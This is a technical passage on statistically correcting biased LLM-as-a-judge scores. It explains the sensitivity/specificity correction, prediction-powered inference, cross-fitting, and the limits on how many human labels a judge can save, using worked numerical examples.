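Even an honestly tested judge gives biased scores. Suppose the judge in the example passes 40% of 10,000 new answers, and the team wants to know what share people would pass. The answer depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones, so

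observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in all three inputs. The table shows the result if the team estimates sensitivity and specificity from the same 60 labels it used to choose the prompt.

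| Labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dev labels | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.45 |
| 200 fresh labels | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |

The interval from the dev labels does not include 0.24. If 2,400 of the 10,000 answers are good, the judge passes about 2,100 of them and 1,900 of the 7,600 bad ones. That is 25% of the bad answers, but the estimate from the dev labels is 10%, so the correction removes too few bad answers.

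Overfitting can raise or lower the corrected rate. The result would be 0.39 if only the specificity were inflated, and 0.21 if only the sensitivity were. When both are inflated, the two errors partly cancel, so a plausible corrected rate is no evidence that the inputs are right.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rate of all six models they examined, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

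The correction can also be less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues find that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and there are many labels, the corrected estimate is more precise than the average of the same number of human labels only if the true pass rate is between about 0.17 and 0.83. If sensitivity and specificity are equal but below about 0.85, the corrected estimate is not more precise at any pass rate.

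The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones. This assumption may fail if the new system writes longer answers and the judge is more likely to pass long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers, which needs more labels. The assumption is especially doubtful once developers have tuned a system against the judge.

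### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction starts with the judge's average over many outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge on a labelled sample:

estimate = judge's mean on N unlabelled outputs + mean of (human label − judge's verdict) on n labelled outputs

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the example, people passed 48 of the 200 labelled answers (0.24) and the judge passed 80 (0.40), so the average difference, human minus judge, is −0.16. If the judge passes 40% of the 10,000 new answers, the estimate is 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24, the same as the human pass rate on the labelled answers. If the judge passes 43% of them, the labelled sample probably contained fewer good answers than usual, and the estimate rises to 0.27.

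It works with scores on any scale, not only passes and fails. It can also give the judge less weight by multiplying both the judge's mean and its verdicts in the formula by a number λ. The best λ depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the human labels. This table compares the methods on the example, assuming the 200 labelled answers are a random sample of the kind of answer the team wants to score.

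| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Human labels alone | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight (λ ≈ 0.47) | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.29 |

The correction by sensitivity and specificity has an advantage when the share of good answers in the labelled sample differs from that in the answers being scored. If the team had labelled equal numbers of good and bad answers, the average difference between human and judge scores would be about −0.06, and the prediction-powered estimate would be 0.34 instead of 0.24. The correction by sensitivity and specificity would still give 0.24, because it measures the judge's errors on good and bad answers separately.

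Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels for the same reason as the other correction. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, a predictor that reproduces every label it was fitted to. The differences between labels and predictions are then all zero, so the "corrected" estimate is just the predictor's average. Milder overfitting removes part of the correction. With the dev set's sensitivity and specificity, the average difference in the example would be about −0.06 instead of −0.16, which again gives an estimate of 0.34. More unlabelled outputs would not help, because they only make the judge's biased average more precise.

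### Reusing labels through cross-fitting

A team with few labels may not want to set any aside for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses cross-fitting, the rotation described earlier, so that every label can be used both to build the judges and to correct their scores. With ten judges, the team averages all their scores on the unlabelled outputs, then subtracts the judges' average error, measuring each judge on the labels held out from it.

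The resulting estimate is unbiased because each labelled output in the comparison is as new to its judge as the unlabelled outputs are. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that this holds for any algorithm that builds the judges, so it would also hold for a prompt optimiser. It would not hold if someone had read all the labels before writing the rubric that every judge starts from.

The confidence interval also requires the ten judges' verdicts to become more alike as the number of labels grows. Zrnic and Candès expect this to hold for any method that is not too sensitive to a single label, but acknowledge that it is difficult to verify for complex models. Prompt optimisers may not meet this condition, since repeated runs can produce quite different prompts. The estimate would then still be right on average, but its interval could be too narrow.

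The compute required is another obstacle, because the team has to run ten searches and score every unlabelled output ten times. *MEC* (2026) describes a version in which one model built on all the labels scores the unlabelled outputs. This takes less compute, but the correction is then calculated from the errors of the other judges, so the result is no longer exactly unbiased unless all the judges make similar errors.

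Zrnic and Candès tested their method on conventional machine-learning models, not judges. When they estimated deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images with 319 labels, it gave narrower intervals than either using the labels alone or using some labels to train the model and the rest for correction. Chernozhukov and colleagues used language models to predict how participants in a basic-income trial would answer survey questions, and had labels for 10% of the participants. Compared with using the labels alone, fixed predictions reduced the variance by 8.5% to 42.7%, depending on the question. Also fitting models to the labels, with cross-fitting, raised the reduction only to between 15.3% and 45.6%. If judges behave similarly, a team might do nearly as well by leaving the judge unoptimised and using all the labels for the correction.

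### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve for pass or fail scores. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then n human labels with the judge's help are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels without it. The limit applies to every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box and labels a random sample. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ reaches it when unlabelled outputs are plentiful. In the example, ρ² is 0.30, so the 200 labels are worth about 284.

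Their main theorem applies when a judge's agreement with people is at least 0.5 but no higher than the pass rate of the system it evaluates. In that case, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose people pass 90% of a chatbot's answers and the judge agrees with them on 88%. A team that needed 200 human labels without the judge will still need at least 100, however many answers the judge scores.

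Comparing the judge with a rule that passes every answer makes the condition easier to understand. That rule would agree with people on 90% of the answers without reading them, which is more often than this judge does. As systems improve, more judges will do worse than the rule. The limit is looser for judges that do better than the rule, and it is a factor of four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot.

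A judge can agree with people often and still save no human labelling if its verdicts do not correlate with theirs. For example, if people pass 90% of the answers, a judge that passes 90% at random would agree with them on 82% and have no overall bias, but its verdicts would have no correlation with the human labels.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving for real judges on MMLU's exam questions and MT-Bench's chatbot questions. The saving stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU increased the saving, but it still stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

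A judge can save more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Labelling a carefully chosen sample instead of a random one may also help, although it rarely raised the factor above two in their tests. They mention specialised evaluators as another way to avoid the limit when training data is abundant, but a metric optimised on a few dozen labels does not have that much data.

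### Ranking metrics by the annotation they save

If human labels correct the metric's bias, a team could choose the metric that saves the most labels rather than the one that agrees most closely with people. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) develop this idea for comparing translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. For each pair of systems, they calculate the difference between the two systems' scores on every source text, once with human scores and once with the metric's. They then square the correlation between the two sets of differences and average the result over all pairs to get the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.40 means that the metric saves about 40% of the human labels without losing precision, provided there are many unlabelled texts.

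They tested the approach on six datasets from the WMT translation conferences. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Prediction-powered intervals with the same judge came close to 95% and were narrower than those from human labels alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals, though much less than the trained metric MetricX. The ratio also produced more stable rankings of metrics than the usual system-level measures of agreement, because it uses every text instead of one average per system.

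The ratio is a poor guide to how a metric will perform on its own, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. A metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher can therefore get a high ratio. Such a metric is useful when human labels correct it, but without them it would rank the systems backwards, and optimising a system against it would make the system worse.

For an optimised metric, the ratio has to be calculated on labels that were not used to optimise it. In the earlier calculation for AutoMetrics, a mixture of five useless metrics correlated with the 37 training labels at about 0.58. Squaring this gives 0.34, so the mixture would seem to reduce the number of labels needed by a third, when it actually doesn't reduce it at all.

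Small labelled samples cause problems even without a search. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard prediction-powered test found false differences between systems too often when labels were few. A permutation test was more reliable. They also recommend having people rate both systems on the same texts, because using different texts for each system increased the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. That increase could cancel out any saving from using the metric.
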